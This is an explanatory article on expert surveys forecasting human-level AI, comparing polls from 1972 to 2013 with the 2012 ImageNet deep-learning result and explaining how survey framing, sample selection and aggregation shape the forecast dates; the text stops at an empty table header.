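# Expert forecasts of human-level AI before and after the 2012 deep learning breakthrough

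## The 2012 result and what it takes to detect a change in forecasts

Human-level AI loosely means artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Researchers have guessed when it will arrive for as long as the field has existed, and some have run polls on the question since 1972. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research group AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, has 20 such polls. Their respondents range from some of the most-cited authors in AI to one enthusiast's acquaintances.

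Machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules) changed course in autumn 2012. A deep neural network, a program built from many layers of simple adjustable units, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The polls do not clearly show that AI researchers brought forward their expected dates for human-level AI afterwards. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and got later dates than pollsters had got in 2012 and 2013, although 67% of those researchers said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first.

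### The contest of October 2012

ImageNet is a database of millions of labelled photographs, and its makers ran a yearly contest on it from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 they gave entrants 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories to train their programs, which then had to label new pictures. Under the rules in ImageNet (2012), a program could make five guesses per picture and scored an error only if all five were wrong, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple. The organisers sent participants preliminary results on 8 October and released the full results on 13 October.

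The winners were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who entered under the name SuperVision. Their network later became known as AlexNet, after Krizhevsky (Understanding AI, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*). Its official error rate was 16.4% when trained only on the supplied data and 15.3% with extra images (ImageNet, 2012). The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%. The winning entries had reached 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so the best of the other 2012 entries was roughly level with the previous year's winner.

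The method surprised people as much as the score did. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and quotes three deep learning pioneers, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, who said that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" networks of this type until the 2012 contest. A year later the vast majority of entrants used them. The contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, call 2012 a turning point in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The size of the jump depends on how it is measured. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates it at three years of progress at the earlier pace using the raw error rate, four using a logarithmic scale and six using the inverse of the error rate. None of these figures is firm, because the earlier trend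 is based on only two contests.

Although the 2012 result was about labelling photographs, a researcher who extrapolated from the pace of progress could have moved their date for human-level AI earlier, having just seen several years' worth of progress arrive at once. Someone who believed that AI lacked some central technique had seen a neglected one beat the specialists' tools, and might conclude that fewer inventions were still needed. A researcher could also reasonably reject both inferences, because labelling pictures is far from doing a job, and three to six years of progress on a single benchmark is small compared with the several decades that most poll respondents expected. Researchers who had already assumed that breakthroughs of this size would happen occasionally had little reason to change their forecasts. Unchanged poll results would therefore not prove that researchers were being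 stubborn.

### How a timeline is recorded

In this literature, a timeline is a person's expectation of when human-level AI will arrive. Pollsters usually treat it as a curve, *F(t)*, the probability the person gives to human-level AI having arrived by the end of year *t*. *F* never falls as *t* increases, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Pollsters usually ask respondents for only three points on the curve, the years in which *F* reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

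Suppose a researcher at the end of 2012 gives 2025, 2045 and 2090 as her 10%, 50% and 90% dates for human-level AI. She thinks there is one chance in ten that it arrives by 2025, four in ten that it arrives between then and 2045, four in ten between 2045 and 2090, and one in ten that it comes later or not at all. People often report such an answer as "she predicts human-level AI in 2045", which is misleading, because she thinks it just as likely that it won't have arrived by then. Her forecast is also lopsided, with 20 years between the 10% and 50% dates and 45 years between the 50% and 90% dates. Most respondents' answers have this shape, because the arrival date can't be in the past but can be any distance into the future.

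Asking for years in this way is the fixed-probabilities framing. A pollster can instead ask how likely the event is within 10, 25 or 50 years, which is the fixed-years framing. If we join the researcher's three points with straight lines, starting from zero in 2012, her answers should be about 8%, 34% and 65%. A perfectly consistent person's answers would lie on the same curve under either framing, but Grace and colleagues found that the framing affected the answers to every prediction question they asked.

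If AlexNet impresses our researcher, she might make all three of her dates five years earlier. Or she might decide that an early arrival has become more plausible but keep her main expectation, and move only her earliest date, from 2025 to 2020. The 50% date, which headlines report, would then not reflect her change of mind.

The 50% date can also move later when nobody has changed their mind. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2016, our researcher has to spread the roughly 3% of probability she had placed on the previous four years over the remaining ones. Her 50% date then moves from 2045 to about 2047, and if human-level AI still has not arrived by the end of 2025, it moves to about 2051. Müller and Bostrom (2016) also remark in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions of AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever people are asked. Someone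 with that habit would have said 2036 in 2011 and 2041 in 2016 without becoming more pessimistic. It therefore matters whether one compares calendar years or the number of years from the survey date, since this drift alone can produce a difference of four or five years between two surveys.

### When somebody answers "never"

Pollsters have to combine individual answers to get a group's date, and a few extreme answers can distort the result. Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick any year from 2012 to 5000, or tick a box marked "never". If five people gave 50% dates of 2030, 2040, 2045, 2060 and 5000, the median, or middle answer, would be 2045. The mean would be 2635, which is far from all five answers. Outliers can only pull the mean later, because nobody can pick a year before 2012.

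In the real poll the effect was milder but still clear. The median 50% date across all respondents was 2040, and the mean was 2081. This is why nearly every comparison of timelines uses medians, and why a quoted "average" forecast needs to be checked for whether it is a mean or a median before it is compared with another.

An answer of "never" is harder to handle than 5000 because it is not a number. If the fifth person in the example answers "never" and the pollster leaves her out, the median of the remaining four falls to between 2040 and 2045. If the pollster ranks her after every named year, the median stays at 2045. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their averages. This hardly matters at the 50% level, where only 7 of 170 respondents ticked "never", but 28 did at the 90% level. Ranking those 28 last would put the middle respondent about three-fifths of the way up the list of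 named years instead of halfway, so the published 90% date of 2075 is probably somewhat early as a summary of the whole group.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, then averaged the probabilities for each future year instead of averaging dates. A respondent who expects human-level AI in 5000 therefore adds almost nothing to the aggregate forecast for earlier years, and cannot delay the result by centuries. But if one respondent in five gives no chance at all, the aggregate cannot exceed 80%, so the group has no 90% date. The aggregate's 50% date can also differ from the median of the individual 50% dates, so a gap between two surveys may come partly from how the answers were combined.

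### What a clean test would need

To find out whether experts changed their forecasts after AlexNet, researchers would ideally ask the same kind of people the same question before and after October 2012.

The wording has to match because small changes in it move the answers by decades. Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by which they meant machines that equal or beat the typical person's performance in most professions. Grace and colleagues used the same term for a harder target, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. As they point out, a person whose opinions never changed should still give a later date for the harder target. They also asked some respondents a logically similar question about the "full automation of labor", and the 50% date was 77 years later than for HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting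 and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still lists framing and the selection of respondents among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

Who gets surveyed matters because forecasts differ between groups by more than a contest could plausibly shift them. Some polls drew on conferences about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term preferred by researchers who aim directly at human-level systems. AI Impacts expects these researchers to be optimistic, because optimists are more likely to join the field, but adds that they may also know the most about it. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, reviewed the older surveys and found that in most of them the participants were mainly not AI scientists, or were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were not selected by an objective rule. Forecasts vary even among published machine learning researchers. In the 2016 survey,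 respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, against 74 for those from North America. If the next sample included more of one group, the overall forecast would move even if nobody had changed their mind. Researchers would ideally question the same people twice. A workable substitute is to invite everyone who meets a fixed rule, such as having published at a particular conference, and apply the same rule again later.

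The measurements also need to be close to the event. A comparison of forecasts from 2006 and 2016 would reflect ten years of other news as well.

No survey provides all three, but some come close. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel polled participants at an AGI conference, and in December 2012 Müller and Bostrom polled participants at a later conference in the same series. The two groups were similar and were polled on either side of the contest, but the 2009 poll had only 21 respondents and covered different targets, such as passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human). In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 people at a machine intelligence conference a question very similar to the 2012 one. The best repeated series is the one AI Impacts and its collaborators began with the 2016 survey. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*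 (2023), almost all its questions have stayed identical, and the invitations go to authors at leading conferences. However, the series began three and a half years after the contest, too late to include earlier forecasts.

### The order of events

AI Impacts lists the 2016 survey under 2015, the year of the conferences whose authors received invitations. Grace and colleagues collected the answers in May and June 2016, which is the date that matters here.

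- 1972: Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence.
- 2005: Bainbridge surveyed 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies", few of whom worked in AI.
- 2006: the organisers of AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, put multiple-choice questions to the audience, who answered on wireless voting devices.
- 2007: Bruce Klein ran an informal poll that drew 888 participants.
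- 2009: Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 participants at the AGI conference.
- 2011: Sandberg and Bostrom questioned 35 participants at the Winter Intelligence Conference.
- 2011–2012: Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 people, about half of them working on AGI.
- October 2012: ImageNet's organisers released the contest results.
- November 2012: Müller and Bostrom polled participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI; 43 answered.
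- December 2012: they polled participants of two AGI conferences in Oxford; 72 answered.
- April 2013: they polled members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; 26 answered.
- May 2013: they polled 100 of the most-cited living authors in AI; 29 answered.
- May–June 2016: 352 machine learning researchers answered Grace and colleagues.
- 2017: Toby Walsh surveyed 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts.
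- 2018: Gruetzemacher surveyed 164 people at three AI conferences.
- 2019: GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, surveyed 296 machine learning authors.
- 2022 and October 2023: AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey with 738 and then 2,778 researchers, as Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report.
- December 2024: 1,580 researchers answered the fourth round, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.
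- April–May 2026: the Forecasting Research Institute put timeline questions to its standing panel of experts, with results in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The polls that writers most often use to show expert opinion before deep learning date from 2012–2013, which is slightly too late. Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire is dated September 2012, before the contest result was known, but respondents answered it one to seven months after the result. The philosophers and theorists who replied in November 2012 may never have heard of ImageNet, and the questionnaire had no question about it. At least the first two groups were probably giving opinions they had held for some time.

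The evidence from before the 2012 result comes from 2011 and earlier, and from Kruel's interviews. AI Impacts gives only the years of those interviews, so a few of the last answers could date from after October 2012.

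## What researchers expected before 2012

Forecasts from before the ImageNet result come from seven polls, one series of interviews and scattered individual predictions. None of the pollsters sampled authors at machine learning conferences, whom AI Impacts and its collaborators have surveyed since 2016. Some polled people who were trying to build human-level AI and got dates mostly between 2035 and 2050. Others polled wider groups of scientists, who gave later dates or said "never".

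### The poll of 1972

British AI researcher Donald Michie published the oldest poll in 1973 as a graph and a few lines of text. In it, 67 computer scientists estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level". Little is known about the method, and AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, could not tell whether Michie ran the poll himself. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably head counts, with five people not answering. If so, nobody expected human-level AI within 5 years, one person chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or around 2022.

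These answers don't fit the field's reputation for early overconfidence. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000; *Timeline of AI timelines* lists both. Open Philanthropy (2016), the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, cites a claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By April 1972 McCarthy was more cautious, writing to Michie that such machines were probably possible but that nobody knew how long they would take, because some fundamental discoveries were still needed.

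Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the predictions in Michie's poll could still come true. That share fell in 2022, when the 50-year predictions expired, and only the 25 people who chose "more than 50" can still be right. Even so, most of the computer scientists in the poll were far more cautious than the few whose predictions became famous. They answered in the same year that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, an attack on the whole project of AI, and a year before the critical Lighthill report on British AI research, so some of the early enthusiasm may already have worn off.

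### Wider groups of scientists, 2005 and 2006

AI Impacts knows of no other poll on the question from the next three decades. In 2005 Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies" (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science) when people would have the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". Their median answer was 2085, the latest median from any poll before 2012. AI Impacts looked up an arbitrary sample of the contributors and found a division director at the US National Science Foundation, someone from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and someone from HP's laboratories. Most of the contributors were informed outsiders to AI, though they may have known a great deal about large research programmes.

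The 2006 vote at Dartmouth College is more informative. It was held at AI@50, which marked 50 years since the workshop that gave the field its name. The audience included all the living participants of the original event, a group of graduate students with funding from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and a few theoreticians. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the voters as academic AI researchers who mostly did not work on AGI. One question was when, at the earliest, "machines will be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The phrase echoes the 1955 proposal for the original workshop, which was based on the conjecture that a machine could be made to simulate every feature of intelligence.

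Of the 123 people who voted, 6 chose "within 10 years", 3 chose 11 to 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50 years, 50 chose more than 50 years and 50 chose "never". So at the field's anniversary, 41% of the voters rejected its founding conjecture, and another 41% did not expect it to be fulfilled until after 2056.

The organisers asked two other questions that day. The first was when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 44 said within 50 years or that we already did, and only 21% said "never". The second was when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough for the same purpose, and 51 of 110 voters said within 50 years. So about half the voters on each question expected the necessary understanding by 2056, but only 19% expected the machines by then.

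Abstentions can't explain the gap. Even if all 34 people who voted on the first question but not the second had been sceptics, 36% would still have expected the understanding within 50 years, almost double the share expecting the machines. Some voters may have thought that engineers would need decades to turn the knowledge into a machine. Others probably balked at "every other aspect", which includes traits such as humour and taste. Many of the 41% who said "never" might have given a date for a less demanding goal, such as a machine that could do most jobs.

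### People who wanted to build it

A year after AI@50, Bruce Klein asked people online "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" and received 888 answers, with a median between 2030 and 2050. Klein worked for Novamente, a company trying to build AGI, and for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with machines more intelligent than humans. AI Impacts could find out only that the respondents were his acquaintances. Despite the large sample, his result is weak evidence of anything beyond the opinions in one enthusiast's circle.

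Seth Baum, Ted Goertzel and Ben Goertzel, also of Novamente, surveyed a smaller group more carefully at the AGI-09 conference in Washington in March 2009. Of their 21 respondents, eleven were academics (six of them PhD students), six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, two did research at large corporations, one was an administrator at a non-profit and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research. They all answered on paper, and the survey was not anonymous.

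Baum and the Goertzels broke human-level AI into milestones. For each one, they asked for a best-guess date and the dates by which it was 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% likely.

| Milestone | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a third-grade school exam (for nine-year-olds) | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Doing Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

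The 50% dates are medians of the best guesses, which most respondents seem to have treated as even-odds dates. The only thing the group agreed on about the order of the milestones was that the fourth, superhuman intelligence, would not come before the others. One respondent thought Nobel-quality work might come before the Turing test, because a machine passing as human would have to hide its superior abilities. Another expected machines to pass the school exam first, through advances in language processing that would not amount to a child's intelligence. The Turing test was also ambiguous. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the pollsters told respondents who asked for clarification to assume an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might bluff its way through five minutes. AI Impacts infers that they had ordinary social conversation in mind, which is much easier than doing most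 people's jobs.

In August 2011 the journalist James Barrat and Ben Goertzel ran a two-question poll of 60 people at the AGI-11 conference. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and almost 90% expected it before 2100, so the median forecast was 2030 or later.

Seven months earlier, on 16 January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute had polled a more mixed audience at their Winter Intelligence conference. They asked when there would be a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The 35 respondents included eight people from AI and robotics, eight from computer science and engineering, and six philosophers. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) report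 in *Machine Intelligence Survey* that the middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080, with the earliest at 2030 and the latest at 3050. Two people thought human-level machine intelligence was impossible, and three more put the chance of it ever happening between 50% and 90%.

Sandberg and Bostrom described their group as somewhat more pessimistic than the AGI-09 participants, and Müller and Bostrom later called it more "guarded", although the two audiences overlapped heavily. Part of the difference arose because the two groups were forecasting different things. AGI-09's Nobel milestone, forecast for 2045, is the fairer comparison with a machine capable of scientific creativity, and it leaves a five-year gap at the 50% level. The gap at the 90% level is still half a century, but with samples of 21 and 35 people, a few extreme answers could account for much of it.

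Alexander Kruel's interviews gave a median 50% date 15 years earlier than Sandberg and Bostrom's Winter Intelligence poll. He emailed his questions to 37 people, and the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2025, 2035 and 2070. He asked about an AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and told respondents to assume favourable political and economic conditions. The narrower list of skills and the favourable assumptions both lead to earlier dates, so a respondent could consistently have given Kruel 2035 and Sandberg and Bostrom 2050. Kruel also varied his wording, and at least one interviewee got a question almost identical to Sandberg and Bostrom's.

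### Bias or knowledge

Most people who went to AGI conferences or moved in those circles expected human-level AI around the middle of the century or sooner. Most of the AI@50 audience, polled a year before Klein's respondents, did not expect it that soon. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to be too optimistic: optimists tend to join the field, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take.

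The blog post *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010) objected that the people who attend a conference like AGI-09 are the AI researchers most likely to believe that machines can become generally intelligent. Ben Goertzel, who helped run the polls at AGI-09 and AGI-11, was himself optimistic. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of superhuman AI, that he had called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", on the condition that people really tried, and now gave himself seven years.

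Underestimating how long one's own project will take is an error, and correcting for it means pushing the dates later. But optimists joining the field doesn't show that they are wrong, because some may have joined after seeing good evidence that others had ignored. People who consider human-level AI impossible will also tend to choose other work, and so appear in the wider samples instead. Social pressure may have added to the scepticism in those samples. In 2009 the AI researcher Shane Legg wrote that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would label them cranks. If he was right, academics in mainstream AI departments had a reason to sound sceptical regardless of the evidence.

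Goertzel and colleagues defended their respondents' sincerity by pointing to a question about money. Asked to imagine $100 billion a year for AGI research, the respondents moved their dates by only a few years, and several thought the money would slow the field down by drawing in people who cared more about funding than research. People who were simply promoting their field would hardly have answered like this. However, underestimating a project is usually an honest mistake, so sincerity is no protection against it. (The figure was not even the same for everyone, since a typo on some forms made it $1 billion.)

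The strongest argument for taking AGI researchers' forecasts seriously is that they had thought about the question more than anyone else. Someone who had spent years on computer image labelling or medical diagnosis knew one part of AI very well, but probably had little occasion to work out what a machine would need in order to do everything. In 2009, however, nobody had built human-level AI, and it's unclear how much weight expertise in such an unproven field deserves.

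Sandberg, writing as Anders3 (2011) in *When will we get our robot overlords?*, reported no real differences between the answers that philosophers, AI people and other academics gave in the Winter Intelligence survey. He suspected that people who tend to answer such surveys share "a fairly similar mental model". This suggests that interest in the subject, more than technical background, explains the agreement among these polls. But the evidence is thin. With 35 people spread across four fields, only a huge difference would have been detectable, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not list the forecast dates among the answers they tested for group differences. They told readers to take the whole exercise "with a large grain of salt".

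They also asked for one forecast that could soon be checked. A month after the conference, IBM's Watson was due to play two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and the median participant gave it a 64.5% chance of winning. Watson won. The enthusiasts were therefore not wildly overconfident about a program already in the news, but one event is far too little evidence to judge their forecasting, especially over forty years.

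### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. If researchers do always predict twenty years out of habit, their poll answers are not evidence about the state of the field.

The evidence usually cited comes from collections of public predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found that predictions most often placed it 15 to 25 years in the future. This was equally true of experts and non-experts, and the predictions disagreed widely. AI Impacts reanalysed the MIRI collection and found that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions. Those from before 1980 appeared more optimistic, although the respondents to Michie's much larger poll were not.

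The polls do not show the same thing. The table below gives the distance from each poll to the middle answer.

| Poll | Middle answer | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 50 years | 50 |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 2085 | 80 |
| AI@50, 2006 | more than 50 years | over 50 |
| Klein, 2007 | 2030–2050 | 23–43 |
| AGI-09, 2009 (Turing test) | 2040 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
| AGI-11, 2011 | 2030 or later | 19 or more |
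| Kruel, 2011–2012 | 2035 | about 24 |

Only Kruel's interviewees clearly gave forecasts in the 15-to-25-year range, though Klein's respondents and the AGI-11 participants may have done so too. All three groups consisted largely of AGI researchers or enthusiasts. The other groups expected human-level AI in 30 to 80 years. "Twenty years away" describes a common type of public prediction and fits some enthusiasts, but it doesn't fit the answers scientists gave when surveyed as a group.

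The most likely reason for the difference is that people choose whether to make a public prediction. Someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years can write an exciting book about it, but someone who expects it in 2150, or never, usually has no reason to publish a date, so collections of published dates miss most such people. Polls include them even if the question bores them. The collections also give polls the wrong weight, since Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted Michie's as one prediction, although dozens of people answered it.

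The joke has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the typical published prediction has stayed about 20 years ahead, which the MIRI collection roughly supports. In the strong version, each forecaster keeps moving the date later as time passes. The collection can't test this because it consists of single statements by different people, and a test needs the same person's forecasts from several years. Goertzel's countdown from ten years to seven is a small piece of evidence against the strong version, and Shane Legg's forecasts are evidence against it over a much longer period.

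### Shane Legg's forecast

In 2009 Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute at University College London. Every December he reviewed his predictions on his blog. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, posted on 7 December, Legg (2009) wrote that for the previous ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. To be more precise, he had now worked out a full probability distribution. His most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He said that he had not become more pessimistic, and that the average was later because of the probability he gave to the 2030s.

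He based the date on trends in computing power and on neuroscience. Supercomputer speeds had grown exponentially for fifty years, and he expected them to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle, and that the open question was whether people could find the right algorithms. On that question, he argued that researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and that the hard part was the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which builds layered models of the world.

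The narrow range was the weakest point of Legg's forecast, and Carl Shulman attacked it in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window if equally clever and well-informed people disagreed. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He also doubted that Tenenbaum's field had much to offer AGI. He admitted that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked, which is also a problem with the AGI polls.

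Legg, who reviewed his forecast every year, gave two more before AlexNet. Kruel asked him for his 10%, 50% and 90% dates for human-level machine intelligence, and he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. Then on 31 December 2011 he wrote that his prediction was unchanged and described it as a lopsided (log-normal) curve with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. If that curve starts at the time of writing, its 50% date is about 2027 and its 90% date about 2036. The 50% date is close to the one he gave Kruel, but the 90% date is about 14 years earlier.

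Shane Legg's central date did not move after the deep learning breakthrough. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI*, a repost of a press report, quotes a later interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, five years before 2028, in which Legg still put the chance of AGI by that year at 50–50. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* covers a more recent interview in which he gave the same odds and year. By then he distinguished "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, and which he expected to follow three to six years later.

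Whether this counts as a change depends on what he meant in 2009. "Roughly human level" sounds closer to the minimal version, in which case his forecast has been stable since then. If he meant the full version, his date has slipped to the early or middle 2030s. Either way, his central date has come closer, from 19 years away in 2009 to about two, instead of staying twenty years away. But 2025, the single year he considered most likely, passed without his announcing that AGI had arrived.

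Legg's forecast stayed steady after 2012 because AlexNet's success was roughly what he had expected. He had written in 2009 that he thought methods of this kind would work. He is also famous partly because his date still looks reasonable, and someone who had predicted human-level AI by 2016 with equal confidence would be cited less often. His record is therefore evidence of what one well-informed optimist thought, but weak evidence of how many others shared his view.

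### What they expected of neural networks

Most pollsters did not ask about methods, so it is hard to say how much AlexNet surprised their respondents. The best evidence comes from AGI-09, where the form listed eight approaches that might lead to the first AGI, including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge. No single technique had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory did best. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports as one of its main findings that a strong majority preferred the last option, a design that integrated several approaches, which was also Ben Goertzel's own approach.

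In 2009, members of the AGI community expected human-level AI in about thirty years through some combination of methods, so their forecasts did not depend on neural networks in particular. Most of them would have seen a major success for one of those methods as moderately good news. That makes a large shift in their forecasts after 2012 less likely, whatever they thought of the 2012 contest.

The Winter Intelligence participants answered a broader question about how closely the first human-level machine would resemble the brain. Of 32 answers, 8 favoured a direct copy of a brain in software, 12 a design inspired by biology and 12 something completely artificial. Neural networks are inspired by biology, but so are many other designs, so the middle answer doesn't necessarily indicate support for neural networks. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI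 was less than five years away. Many answers described copying or matching an animal's brain, from a mouse to a monkey, and others mentioned the Turing test or an AI that could do AI research. Only one came close to the subject of ImageNet, naming the ability to pick out particular objects, such as parking spaces or dining chairs, from an unsorted set, and none mentioned progress in training neural networks.

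Legg was more specific than any of the groups. In 2009 he guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) and several related methods would produce models good enough "to essentially fill the role of cortex" in an AGI. He noted that a recent paper had reported training such networks about 100 times faster on graphics cards than on ordinary processors. In his December 2011 post he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learnt rather than programmed in.

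Some people in mainstream machine learning had also noticed the change before October 2012. A contributor to the machine learning blog that later published *Deep Learning 2012* counted four sessions on neural networks at the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning, and wrote that neural networks seemed to be making a comeback, though it might be too early to call. *Deep Learning 2012* lists image recognition last among four signs of a great year, after a win in a data-science competition, wide adoption in speech recognition and support from industry. Specialists who followed the field this closely would have begun to revise their opinion of neural networks before the ImageNet result, so their forecasts, which would be the most useful, are hard to classify as "before" or "after".

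## The expert polls of 2012 and 2013

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Vincent Müller, a philosopher working in Thessaloniki and Oxford, and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. Most earlier pollsters had each surveyed one small audience using their own wording. Müller and Bostrom wanted more respondents, and questions similar enough to the earlier ones to show whether opinions were changing. They received 170 replies, and the main result was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. That date depends heavily on which of the four groups replied.

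### The questionnaire

The form opened by defining high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine's ability to match a typical person in most professions. Müller and Bostrom coined the term for the survey because they thought "human-level intelligence" was too elusive and annoyed some researchers. They also avoided defining their target with phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", because respondents would have linked the form to the people who use them. This can have had only a limited effect, since the form was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence" and the pair told invitees that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

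A definition based on jobs avoids arguments about whether a machine really thinks, but it is ambiguous in other ways. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. Some respondents raised similar problems in remarks that Müller's conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI) published as *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One asked whether a system built for a single profession would count. If so, this respondent was unsure whether the target had already been reached, because that depends on whether "scientist" is one profession or hundreds. Another thought that a bundle of narrow programs might meet the definition without being generally intelligent. Caspar Bowden asked whether HLMI needed a robot body, because a program could be an accountant but not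 a tennis player. People who read the definition differently would give different dates even if they agreed about the future of AI.

After reading the definition, respondents answered four questions. First, they ticked the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Müller and Bostrom put this question first to make people think about what such a machine would involve before estimating when it would arrive. Second, respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, choosing each from a menu of single years up to 5000 or ticking "never". Third, they estimated how likely it was that superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, would exist within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. Fourth, they divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".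 They finished by rating their own expertise and naming their discipline.

When giving dates, respondents had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so their dates are a little earlier than they would otherwise have been. For example, a respondent who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 under this assumption, but also saw a 10% chance that a disaster would stop research for good before then, would give it only a 45% chance overall.

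### The four groups

The first group consisted of the participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI) that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and many were sceptical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. Müller and Bostrom wrote to them more than a year after the conference. About 15 of the 88 participants had come for a workshop on the web and philosophy, and several of these did not reply.

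The second group had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on building AGI and the other on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom announced the poll at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later. Most of the group did technical work aimed at building general intelligence directly.

The third group was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine. Most were senior technical researchers, older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States.

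| Group | Month asked | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
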